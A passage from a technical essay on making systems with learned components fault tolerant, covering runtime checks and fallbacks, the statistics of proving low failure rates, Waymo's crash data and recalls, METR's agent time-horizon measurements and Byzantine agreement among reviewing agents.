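| Unknown images rejected, in three datasets | 83 to 99% | 26 to 90% |
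| All test images rejected, on average | 3.2% | 32.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, as a share of all test images | 18.1% | 5.1% |

The input check was much better at rejecting unknown images, but it let most wrong answers through. The errors it rejected made up at most 3.2 per cent of the images, so the classifier alone must have been wrong on between 18.1 and 21.3 per cent. The input check therefore caught at most 15 per cent of the errors. By the same calculation, the output check caught about three quarters of them, but it also rejected between 21 and 24 per cent of the correct answers, and a car that ignored its detector that often could hardly drive.

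Which check works best depends on the data. On tables of readings from computer networks and control systems, an input check cut a simple classifier's wrong answers from 10.4 to 1.6 per cent while rejecting 13.8 per cent of the inputs. An output check on the same classifier rejected almost nothing. The classifiers in these tests had easier tasks than finding pedestrians in traffic, so the figures can't be used to predict how well the checks would work in a car.

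Combining checks brings back the problem of shared failures. In Bondavalli's image experiments, one classifier with an output check accepted a wrong answer 5.1 per cent of the time, and a different classifier with a different kind of check did so 5.6 per cent of the time. If they had failed independently, both would have done so together about 0.3 per cent of the time. They did so together 4 per cent of the time, so most errors that got past one check also got past the other. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) recommend safety monitors but warn against assuming independence, and want designers to use experimental data on correlated failures where possible.

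A measurement from another sensor would help more than analyzing the same camera image further. Radar or lidar might detect a solid object where the network has found nothing, even if neither can identify it as a woman carrying cardboard. The camera and the second sensor can still fail together in heavy rain, and radar has trouble distinguishing a stationary person from the roadside. But a disagreement between them would provide evidence about the road that the network's confidence score doesn't.

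### Stopping, landing and handing over

An alarm is useful only if the system can then do something safer. The fallback can fail more often than its average reliability suggests, because the system uses it mainly on demands where the main component has already failed. In the earlier example of Eckhardt and Lee's model with a difficulty of 0.5, an alternate fails on one demand in 200 overall, but on one in two when it takes over from a version that has failed. Snow that blinds a car's detector may also hide the hard shoulder where the car is supposed to stop.

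A car can stop quickly. Braking at 4 metres per second squared takes about four seconds and 35 metres from 60 kilometres per hour, and about nine seconds and 163 metres from 130 kilometres per hour. Stopping in its own lane requires little perception, but may leave the car in the way of faster traffic. The hard shoulder is safer, but to reach it the car has to find a gap between other vehicles, which requires much of the perception that may have just failed.

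An aircraft's fallback has to work until the aircraft lands, whereas a car's emergency brake only has to work for a few seconds. Garmin's Autoland, which US regulators first certified in 2020 for a small propeller aircraft, can choose an airport, fly there, land and stop if the pilot is incapacitated. This can take many minutes, and the engine, navigation, controls and Autoland itself have to work throughout, so the fallback needs to be highly reliable in its own right.

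Handing over to a person avoids the need for a second automatic system only if the person is ready. The United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping requires the car to ask the driver to take over and normally to wait at least ten seconds before it begins a stopping manoeuvre. In ten seconds, a car at 60 kilometres per hour travels 167 metres, and an automatic system has to drive it safely over that distance. A human driver can therefore be the fallback for a planned motorway exit or slowly worsening fog, but not for a pedestrian whom the detector has just missed. In the Tempe crash, the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact.

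### Three channels in a car

Several proposed architectures for automated driving give these jobs to separate channels. Hermann Kopetz, a specialist in dependable real-time systems at the Vienna University of Technology, has proposed a well-known version in which one channel drives, a second checks, and a third prepares an emergency stop. A small decision unit chooses which path goes to the steering and brakes.

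The driving channel uses the most capable learned components and repeatedly plans a path for the next few seconds. The checking channel builds its own picture of the road, preferably from different sensors, and tests whether the path crosses an obstacle or leaves the drivable area. As long as the checking channel accepts the path, the decision unit passes it on. The third channel keeps calculating a stopping path from the car's current position. If the planned path fails the check or the driving channel stops sending output, the decision unit switches to the latest stopping path.

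The third channel has to work continuously because the route to a safe stop changes. A hard shoulder that was empty five seconds ago may now have a broken-down lorry on it. Having a path ready also saves the time of planning one after an alarm. If the third channel breaks, the car can still drive, but it has lost its protection and should stop soon, before anything else goes wrong.

With this arrangement, the decision unit doesn't have to determine which picture of the road is correct. When the channels disagree, it stops the car, much as the Swedish railway system turned its signals red when two programs disagreed. Engineers can also keep the decision unit simple enough to verify thoroughly, and run it on redundant hardware. But the checking channel has to recognise whether a path is clear, so in city traffic it may need a neural network of its own. If both networks fail to detect the woman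 with the cardboard, the check passes and the car doesn't use its prepared stopping path.

### When a check and a fallback are enough

Bloomfield and Rushby's case for guards is therefore strongest where three conditions hold. There must be a safety property that a conventional program can check, a measurement that doesn't depend on the learned component, and a safe state that the system can still reach when the alarm comes. The examples meet these conditions to very different degrees:

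| Learned component | Checkable property | Independent measurement | Reachable safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller of a shuttle on an isolated track | Enough room to brake before the barrier | Distance and speed sensors | Standing still |
| ACAS Xu networks | Agreement with the table | The table, compared in advance | The table's own advice |
| Agent that changes server settings | Rules against known hazards | A separate program that reads the server's state | The saved configuration, if the change is reversible |
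| Pedestrian detector in city traffic | No solid object in the path, but not the absence of pedestrians | Radar or lidar, within limits | Standing still, if there is time and no danger from behind |

The table also suggests what designers can do when a condition fails. They can have the electricity company's agent prepare irreversible commands for a person to approve. For the car, the simplest measure is often to slow down. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, so a short-range sensor may detect a person in time even if the network never does.

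## Whether the failure rate can be known

A check that catches 99 per cent of wrong outputs can make a system up to a hundred times safer, but the system's overall safety still depends on how often the learned component is wrong. Engineers can estimate that rate by testing the finished system, unless the rate is too low.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose that a system fails at random at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e⁻ʳᵗ. If engineers test it for t hours and see no failures, they can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate that would have given such a clean run less than a 5 per cent chance. Setting e⁻ʳᵗ = 0.05 gives

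t = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

Testers need about 3,000 hours without a failure to claim fewer than one failure in 1,000 hours. If one failure occurs during the test, they need about 4,700 hours in total, and if two occur, about 6,300.

For the aviation target of one in a billion per hour, the formula gives three billion hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would take 342 years. Butler and Finelli concluded in 1993 that such rates are beyond the reach of experiment. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion that year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what an observer should believe after a clean run. If the observer began by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, the probability that a system with t failure-free hours behind it will survive another x hours is

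t/(t + x)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) revisits this problem for self-driving cars and adds that operational testing is more important for systems that use machine learning, because most of the established ways of gaining confidence in a system don't work for them.

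The target for cars is looser, because human drivers set the standard. Kalra and Paddock used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in *Driving to Safety* (2016). By the same formula, a fleet has to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent would require observing about 96 deaths, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many.

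### What robotaxi mileage supports

Waymo's driverless taxis have driven far enough to allow some of these comparisons. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, published one in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It compared the cars' crash rates over 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with human crash rates in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse.

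How much this mileage can prove depends on how often human drivers have the kind of crash in question:

| Rate among human drivers | Events expected in 56.7 million miles at that rate | Upper limit if a fleet has none, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per million miles | 57 | 5% |
| 1 per 10 million miles | 5.7 | 53% |
| 1 per 100 million miles | 0.57 | 530% |

Crashes with injuries are common enough for a clear result. Serious injuries are rarer, so the 85 per cent figure depends on a handful of crashes and has a wide margin of error, but its direction is clear. Deaths are close to the last row. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a better than even chance of covering this distance without a death, so this mileage provides very little evidence about deaths.

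The figures have persuaded some people outside the field, such as the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin, who called Waymo's results a public health breakthrough in the *New York Times* in December 2025. Wilfried Steiner's slides for IFIP WG 10.4 list the objections of dependability experts. They think 100 million miles is probably not enough, and they want to know how many unusual situations arose and how the cars handled them. They also object that Waymo's cars drive at low speeds in favourable conditions, with remote help from an undisclosed number of people.

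The experts are right about deaths. Driving 100 million miles without a death would support only an upper limit of about three deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. But the objection is too sweeping for injuries. Comparing the cars with human drivers in the same areas also answers part of the complaint about easy conditions. The remote helpers don't invalidate the comparison either, because passengers use the whole service, not just the software. However, the crash rate then describes the cars and their helpers together, and it might change if Waymo employed fewer helpers.

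Failures that many cars share are also hard to see in crash rates per mile. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left a number of Waymo's cars stuck, and its cars have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. Every car runs the same software, so a situation that one car can't handle may cause hundreds to fail at once. The formula treats each mile as a separate trial, but even millions of miles driven without an earthquake provide no evidence about how the fleet would perform in one.

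### Adding evidence from before the test

A test without failures justifies more confidence in a system if engineers already had good reason to expect that result. Bayesian inference combines this prior belief with the test results, but the answer can depend heavily on details of the belief that nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only what the evidence supports, such as "we are 90 per cent sure that the failure rate is below a". It then uses the least favourable prior belief that fits this statement.

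Suppose the assessor has confidence q that the failure rate is at most a, and wants to show that it is at most b, a higher rate. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly a if the assessor is right and barely above b if not. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most b is then at least

q·e⁻ᵃⁿ / (q·e⁻ᵃⁿ + (1 − q)·e⁻ᵇⁿ)

Let b be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and a one tenth of that. The mileage needed for 95 per cent confidence is then:

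| Confidence q before the test | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 70% | 214 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

An assessor who starts with 50 per cent prior confidence gains nothing over the simple formula, while one who starts with 90 per cent needs little more than a quarter of the mileage. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2021) likewise concludes that the method could make the testing feasible if prior confidence is relatively high.

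Justifying the 90 per cent is the hard part. For conventional software, the justification can come from reviews, proofs and a disciplined development process, but learned components mostly lack such evidence. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, therefore expect substantial benefits only if the car's design allows strong expectations of safety before road testing begins. A car that depends entirely on one perception network gives little basis for such expectations, but adding a verified guard gives more, because engineers can make a safety argument about the guard.

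### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby quantified that argument in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012). They consider a system with a complex channel A and a simple channel B, either of which can keep the system safe. They multiply A's probability of failure, p_A, by the probability that B is imperfect, p_B, where a perfect channel is one that will never fail in service. Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities would be unsafe, because demands that are hard for one may also be hard for the other.

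The result takes three steps:

1. The system fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails whenever A does.
3. Whether B is perfect was settled when its designers finished it, so it doesn't vary from one demand to the next. Learning that A has failed, and that the demand is therefore probably a hard one, doesn't make B any more likely to be imperfect.

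Therefore

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

In the driverless shuttle on an isolated track, channel A is a neural network and channel B is the verified braking rule. If the network would drive the shuttle into a barrier on one approach in 1,000, and engineers put the chance of any relevant mistake in the braking rule at one in 1,000, the probability of a collision is at most one in a million per approach. Testing the network to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 approaches without a failure, whereas testing the whole shuttle to one in a million would take about three million approaches.

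The bound holds only if the network is tested on the same mix of approaches as in real service and the braking rule is simple enough for a claim of perfection to be credible. The rule must be perfect for the real track, not merely faithful to its specification. If the designers never considered ice, the rule is imperfect even if they proved the code correct. The formula also leaves out the harm from needless braking, which must be estimated separately.

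The most demanding condition concerns the engineers' own beliefs. Both p_A and p_B are estimates, and one misunderstanding could make both of them wrong. The engineers may have misread how the track's distance sensor works, for example, and used the same wrong assumption in the tests and in the proof. Littlewood and Rushby's remedy is to set aside a probability C for such shared mistakes and assume that the system then always fails:

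P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

If C is one in 100,000, the bound for the shuttle rises from one in a million to about 11 in a million, and 10 of those 11 come from C. More testing of the network would hardly lower the bound.

This result is the best quantitative support for putting guards around learned components, because it requires only a modest reliability figure for the network, which can be tested. It doesn't help with detecting pedestrians, because nobody could credibly claim that a second perception network has more than a tiny chance of being perfect.

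### A rate that depends on the road, the year and the version

A failure rate is an average over the inputs a component receives. Suppose the pedestrian detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 in ordinary conditions and one in 100 on rainy nights. If 1 per cent of its encounters with pedestrians happen on rainy nights, it misses about 2 in 10,000 overall. In a wetter city where the share is 10 per cent, it misses about 11 in 10,000, although its weights haven't changed.

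Conventional programs have this problem too, and reliability engineers have long insisted that tests match the expected use. But testers of a conventional program can at least use its specification to see which kinds of input the designers treated differently and sample each kind, while nobody has a list of such kinds for the detector.

A measured failure rate may also stop applying because the world changes after the test, even if the component stays the same. Electric scooters spread through many cities within a couple of years, and their riders stand upright like pedestrians but move faster. A detector trained before then would have encountered more and more of these unfamiliar road users. The electricity company's agent faces quicker changes, because every new piece of equipment brings alarms and log formats that the agent's developers may never have tested.

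The software in use is usually not the same version that was tested. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues point out that tests support a reliability claim only for the tested version. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks. Each version then covers 24 million miles. Even if no one died in those miles, they would support only an upper limit of 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles, more than eleven times the human rate. The 56.7 million miles in Waymo's comparison were likewise driven by the different versions it ran over several years.

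After an update, an assessor can still use the old version's record as a prior belief about the new one. But retraining can introduce new mistakes, so the assessor has to judge how much of the record carries over.

Reliability growth models address this by fitting a trend across versions. Zhao and colleagues applied such models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, in which a test car left automatic driving and a person took over. They concluded that the models could help plan tests if someone keeps checking and recalibrating the predictions. Planning tests requires much less confidence in the predictions than certifying the next version does.

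Pan and colleagues show that such trends can mislead. They analysed 479 disengagements that four companies reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019. They divided the counts by the miles driven, because a company could have more disengagements just from driving further. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2 per cent a month. But its monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would have if disengagements had occurred independently, and once Pan and colleagues allowed for this, they could no longer distinguish the decline from chance. The rates for Cruise and Pony AI still showed an improvement.

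For language-model agents, it is often impossible even to calculate a failure rate. Pan and colleagues note that public records of AI incidents rarely include how many tasks, hours or tool calls the systems had completed, so a hundred reported incidents could come from ten thousand tasks or ten billion.

### How long an agent works before it fails

The best-known measurements of agents come from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. It gives agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each one. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. The 80 per cent horizon, defined the same way, is shorter.

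The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute that the task would take a person. Long tasks are then harder only because they contain more minutes. The success rate on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is the 50 per cent horizon. It follows that the 80 per cent horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times as long. METR's figures for the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

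If this model were right, engineers could work out high reliabilities from easy measurements. The 99 per cent horizon would be about a seventieth of the 50 per cent horizon, and doubling the length of a task would square its success rate.

Claude Opus 4.5 did not fit a constant hazard rate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR measured its 50 per cent horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes. With a constant hazard rate, its 80 per cent horizon would be 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes.

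Differences between tasks can explain the gap. Suppose that 70 per cent of tasks have a low hazard, with a half-life of ten hours, and 30 per cent have a high hazard, with a half-life of 20 minutes. The overall success rate is then 80 per cent at about 26 minutes and 50 per cent at about 4 hours and 50 minutes. These figures are close to METR's, even though every task in the example has a constant hazard. High-hazard tasks account for most of the failures on short tasks, and the agent fails nearly all high-hazard tasks that last several hours. Ord mentions this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

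METR has direct evidence that an agent's success rate can differ greatly between tasks of similar length. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports on a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone determined its chances, they would have been fairly close to even on every one of these tasks. With six runs per task, METR's current practice, fewer than one task in ten would then have given the same result every time, but about two in three did.

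### Whether the hazard falls during a task

Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve with an extra parameter, k, to the same data. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falling if k is lower and rising if k is higher. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted Hamilton's result that k is about 0.6 for AI agents and withdrew his earlier hypothesis. With k at 0.6, the predicted 80 per cent horizon for Opus 4.5 is 44 minutes, which is closer to 27 minutes but still too long.

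The curve can't establish that the hazard falls during a task. In the example with two kinds of task, the average hazard falls with length only because the hard tasks have already failed. A hazard that did fall during a task would make long tasks more feasible, because an agent that had worked correctly for an hour would be less likely to fail in the next.

Repeated runs can help to separate the two explanations. If a task has a constant hazard, the chance that two separate runs both succeed equals the chance that one run would succeed at a task twice as long. This holds for each task, so it also holds for the average over easy and hard ones. By the same reasoning, the horizon at which four runs all succeed half the time should be a quarter of the single-run horizon. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a study by Merlet Echavarría in which it was shorter by a factor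 of only about 2.3 or 2.4. Success on one run is therefore a stronger sign of success on the next than a constant hazard allows. A falling hazard would make the factor larger than four.

Zhao analyzed METR's data and found no evidence, for any model, that the hazard falls during a task. On the original set of tasks, the results for the five strongest models suggest a rising hazard, as would happen if early mistakes caused later ones. On the newer set, that result disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that people had completed and timed. Another explanation, which Zhao acknowledges, is that difficulty for an AI agent may grow faster than the time a person needs. The analysis is a single-author preprint that depends on assumptions the data can't confirm, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, so the rising hazard is a hypothesis at most. The simpler point, that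 METR's curve cannot show a falling hazard, follows from the mathematics.

Newer models also deviate from Ord's ratio. A constant hazard predicts that the 80 per cent horizon will be 0.32 times the 50 per cent horizon. Zhao fitted METR's type of curve to ten models with horizons of at least 100 minutes on the newer tasks, and nine of the slopes imply a ratio of at most 0.25. On the original tasks, the slope for GPT-5 implies 0.29, so the size of the gap varies between models. METR estimates a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. A ratio based on such an uncertain estimate would mean little.

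The 80 per cent horizon is also uncertain. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, modelled the variation in difficulty explicitly. For what was apparently Opus 4.5, the 80 per cent horizon was about 110 minutes on tasks of typical difficulty for their length, but only about 5 minutes on tasks chosen at random. In a reply, a METR researcher gave the organisation's own figure as 42 minutes, and a statistician who works with METR reported that his estimates for recent models were twice as high as METR's. These disagreements are about a success rate of 80 per cent, which is too low for any critical system.

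The estimated task horizon at a 99 per cent success rate depends heavily on the choice of curve. For Opus 4.5, a constant hazard gives a horizon of about four minutes, and Hamilton's curve with k at 0.6 gives about 15 seconds. Ord notes that METR's curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's but predicts a 99 per cent horizon 20 times as long, and he calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't report them because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

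All these figures also depend on which tasks METR chose. Using the same method, METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen. When it released its newer set of tasks, METR (2026) had measured how long humans took for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data published by OpenAI and Google that agents manage far shorter tasks in those companies' daily work than on benchmarks. The electricity company therefore can't look up its agent's failure rate on METR's chart and would have to measure it on its own alarms.

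### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

An average success rate also doesn't show differences that matter to a designer. Two agents may each succeed 80 per cent of the time, but one always fails at the same fifth of tasks while the other fails at random. The designer can keep the first agent away from the tasks it can't do, once those are known, and can have the second repeat each task and take a vote on the results.

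Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry to define four properties that they measure separately from accuracy:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If it succeeds on a share p of its runs, its score for that task is (2p − 1)². Five successes in five runs score 1, and so do five failures, while four successes score only 0.36.
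- Robustness is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when conditions change. The researchers made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, renamed or reformatted data, and reworded the instructions.
- Predictability is whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety combines how often an agent breaks a rule, such as charging a customer the wrong amount, with how serious the violation is.

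They keep safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents performed 165 general research tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench, running each task five times. Over that period, the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only moderately on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed on a second attempt at a task they had already solved, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the request was reworded.

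Predictability matters most for fault tolerance, because a system can hand over difficult cases only if something indicates which ones they are. Average confidence was closer to the actual success rate in recent models than in earlier ones. But on GAIA, confidence was no better at separating an agent's successes from its failures, and in some of the newest models it was worse. An agent that reports 80 per cent confidence on every task and succeeds at 80 per cent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a supervisor decide which answers to check.

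Rule violations had become markedly rarer, and the most common kind was wrong charges and refunds. But another language model judged the violations, and it can make mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues also tried only one control program per benchmark, and a different program might have produced a different pattern.

The tests are also far too small to establish the low failure rates that critical systems need. By the 3/r formula, an agent that completed all 130 customer service runs without a violation would have shown only that its violation rate is probably below 2.3 per cent. Even that limit is too low, because the runs cover only 26 different tasks, and an agent that handles a task correctly once is likely to do so again. If each task counts as a single trial, the limit is about 11 per cent.

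## Whether the parts can be kept apart

Littlewood and Rushby's bound for a network with a verified guard holds only if the network can't disable the guard. If the network crashes the computer that also runs the shuttle's braking rule, the rule gives no protection, even if its code is perfect. Designers prevent this by dividing a system into fault containment regions, parts built so that a fault in one can't spread to the others.

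Each channel of an Airbus flight control computer has its own hardware, so a short circuit in one leaves the other working. But separate hardware doesn't stop a wrong number from spreading, because the channels exchange data. Designers therefore also need a check at the boundary between channels, run outside the channel that produced the number, because a faulty processor can't be trusted to check itself.

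### One network from camera to steering

A conventional driving system has several boundaries where engineers can add a check. The perception software passes a list of objects to the planning software, which passes a path to the software that controls the steering and brakes. An end-to-end network turns camera images directly into a path or a steering angle. In between, it produces only numbers that nobody has assigned a meaning to.

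At the Kaunas meeting, Wilfried Steiner of TTTech argued that a decomposable design is probably the better choice for safety and security. According to his slides for IFIP WG 10.4, engineers can verify the end-to-end design only as a complete system and have to run it on a fault-tolerant computer. They can place the units of a decomposable design on separate computers of different types, so that one broken computer doesn't affect them all.

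Steiner also describes a check, proposed by Rushby, that requires a readable picture of the road. The car uses its current picture to predict what its sensors should measure a moment later, then compares the prediction with the measurement. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second and a cyclist 40 metres ahead is riding in the same direction at 5. Half a second later, the gap should be 35 metres. If lidar measures 31, something in the picture was wrong. Like any comparison with a second sensor, the check would miss the error if the lidar data passed through a network that made the same mistake.

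IFIP WG 10.4 also argues that organisations increasingly deploy systems that no developer, operator or regulator fully understands, and that a design expressing its designers' intent is easier to audit after a failure. The rapporteur's slides don't record the arguments for end-to-end networks.

Every boundary between modules discards information. If one module passes the next only a list of boxes with speeds, it leaves out a pedestrian's glance over her shoulder unless a developer chose to include it. An end-to-end network can learn to keep whatever information improves its driving. The Tempe crash shows how harmful a boundary can be, because Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever her label changed. Boundaries can also give engineers a false sense of security. In *Looking Forward*, a chapter on the reliability of AI agents, Xing and Lin (2025) warn against rigid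 module boundaries that hide how one layer depends on another.

These are good reasons to expect an end-to-end network to drive well on average, but they don't help to show that it fails rarely enough. Road tests of the complete system can't show that for the rarest accidents either, so Steiner has the better argument about assurance. Engineers could still use an end-to-end network as the driving channel in Kopetz's architecture, provided that it outputs a path and that a separately built channel, with its own sensors and computer, checks the path. The network would have no internal boundaries, but it would be separate from the channel that checks it.

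Developers can also train an end-to-end network to output a list of objects along with its path. A program can compare the list with radar data, but nothing guarantees that the network used the list to choose the path. The network might list a pedestrian correctly and still steer toward her.

A decomposable design can also lose its boundaries when it is implemented. Steiner notes that car makers have to fit the units onto computers within limits on cost, weight and power, often reusing older equipment. If perception and its checker end up on the same processor, one hardware fault can stop both, even though the design shows them as separate units.

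### One model in every car

Even perfect boundaries inside a car don't separate it from other cars with the same software. Suppose one human driver in 100 would drive into floodwater. If 3,000 drivers come to a flooded road, about 30 will drive in. Now suppose a company's software has a 1 in 100 chance of having a flaw that makes all its cars do the same. Averaged over many such companies, 30 cars in 3,000 will still drive in, but for any one company, either none of its cars will or all of them will.

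Waymo's recalls provide real examples. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, covers 3,067 vehicles that could drive past a stopped school bus. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

The cause was an interaction of the kind Leveson describes. Waymo had already designed its cars to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, this older feature could make a car that had stopped for a school bus drive on to get out of its way while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The feature had not caused this behaviour before, so a change to one function had made another dangerous.

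Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known incident occurred on 22 September. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour, but no collisions. On 30 October it decided to issue a correction outside its normal release schedule, and it updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritises waiting for the bus over keeping out of its way.

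The flooded-road recall concerned a much older weakness. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists 3,791 affected vehicles, again all with the defect, and software dating back to March 2022. The car detected the water but responded inadequately, which resembles what ISO 21448 calls an insufficiency of specification.

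On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when all these cars could drive. This smaller operational domain made the cars less likely to meet a flooded road. The temporary remedy was a fallback for the whole fleet and didn't require repairing the driving software. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

Identical software therefore has an advantage. One car's encounter with a flood led to protection for 3,791 cars within a day, whereas other drivers learn very little from one human driver's narrow escape. But every car also gets the same correction when that correction doesn't work. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry into the school bus remedy in November 2026 because, NHTSA said, "a majority of incidents occurred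 after" the remedy date.

Most of the incidents came after the update, but it may still have reduced how often they happened. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update, and about twelve months had passed since. If the monthly number of incidents had halved, there would still have been three times as many after the update as before it. The later incidents do show that the update didn't end the problem, but NHTSA has yet to establish whether they have the same cause as the earlier ones.

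There was a similar pattern with closed motorway lanes. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and resumed its motorway service that summer. By November, three of its cars had entered closed construction zones in Burlingame, Waymo had filed another recall for closed lanes, and California had banned the fleet from its motorways, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

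A company can limit such failures by installing a new version in a few cars first. That works best for common problems. The first incident Waymo knows of with the August release came only after wide deployment. A small trial fleet may not meet enough school buses.

### What Byzantine agreement guarantees

Agents that review one another's decisions can have the same weakness even if they share no software. One proposed protection is Byzantine agreement, which lets the working computers in a group agree on a decision even if the faulty ones send conflicting messages.

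Suppose that computers A, B and C in an electricity substation must agree whether to open a circuit breaker, and that one of them may be faulty. A sends its decision to B and C, which then compare what they received. B received "open", but C reports that it received "close". B can't tell whether A sent two different messages or C is misreporting. Because A may be sound, B has to follow its message and choose "open". But if A is faulty, it may have sent "close" to C, which has to choose "close" for the same reason. The two sound computers then make opposite decisions.

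A fourth computer, D, solves the problem. B, C and D send each other the value they received from A, and each takes the majority of its three values. If C misreports, B and D each still have two correct values out of three. If A sent conflicting messages, B, C and D still have the same three values, so they reach the same decision.

In 1980, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that, without unforgeable signatures or similar help, a group needs at least 3f + 1 participants to tolerate f faulty ones. That means four participants for one fault, seven for two and ten for three.

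Many practical systems require 2f + 1 votes for a decision, a number called a quorum. In a group of 3f + 1, any two quorums have at least

2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

members in common. At least one of these is sound, and a sound member doesn't vote for two conflicting decisions.

The proof guarantees that the computers will agree, but not that their decision will be right. If A's sensor is stuck, all four computers can follow the protocol and still open the wrong breaker.

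*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* bases its vote among AI modules on this idea. Esteves-Veríssimo (2026) proposes it for cars in *Why are we still far from safe and secure autonomous vehicles?* Copies of a critical program would run on several differently built controllers, and the car would act only on what they agreed on. He puts the number of copies at 3f + 1, or 2f + 1 if each controller contains a small trusted part that prevents its copy from sending different messages to different receivers.

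### Many votes from one source

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) considers agents that follow the protocol but believe something false. The electricity company might require three of five agents to approve switching off a server. If three of them check the same monitoring cache, and it contains old data showing the server as idle, all three may approve without breaking the protocol. The company then switches off a server that it needs.

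He and Yu don't dispute the 3f + 1 bound. The bound applies to a stated number of faulty participants, while they ask how many separate causes it takes to produce a wrong approval. An engineer could count the three misled agents as faulty, but then one stale cache has caused three faults, and five participants can tolerate only one fault.

Their measure, which they call a structural epistemic cut, is the smallest number of causes that together reach enough reviewers to approve an action. A cause can be a shared source of data or a mistake by a single reviewer. The following cases assume that one cache reaches three reviewers at most and that the others have separate sources:

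| Approvals required | Reviewers who use the cache | Smallest number of causes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | none | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 of 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 3 |

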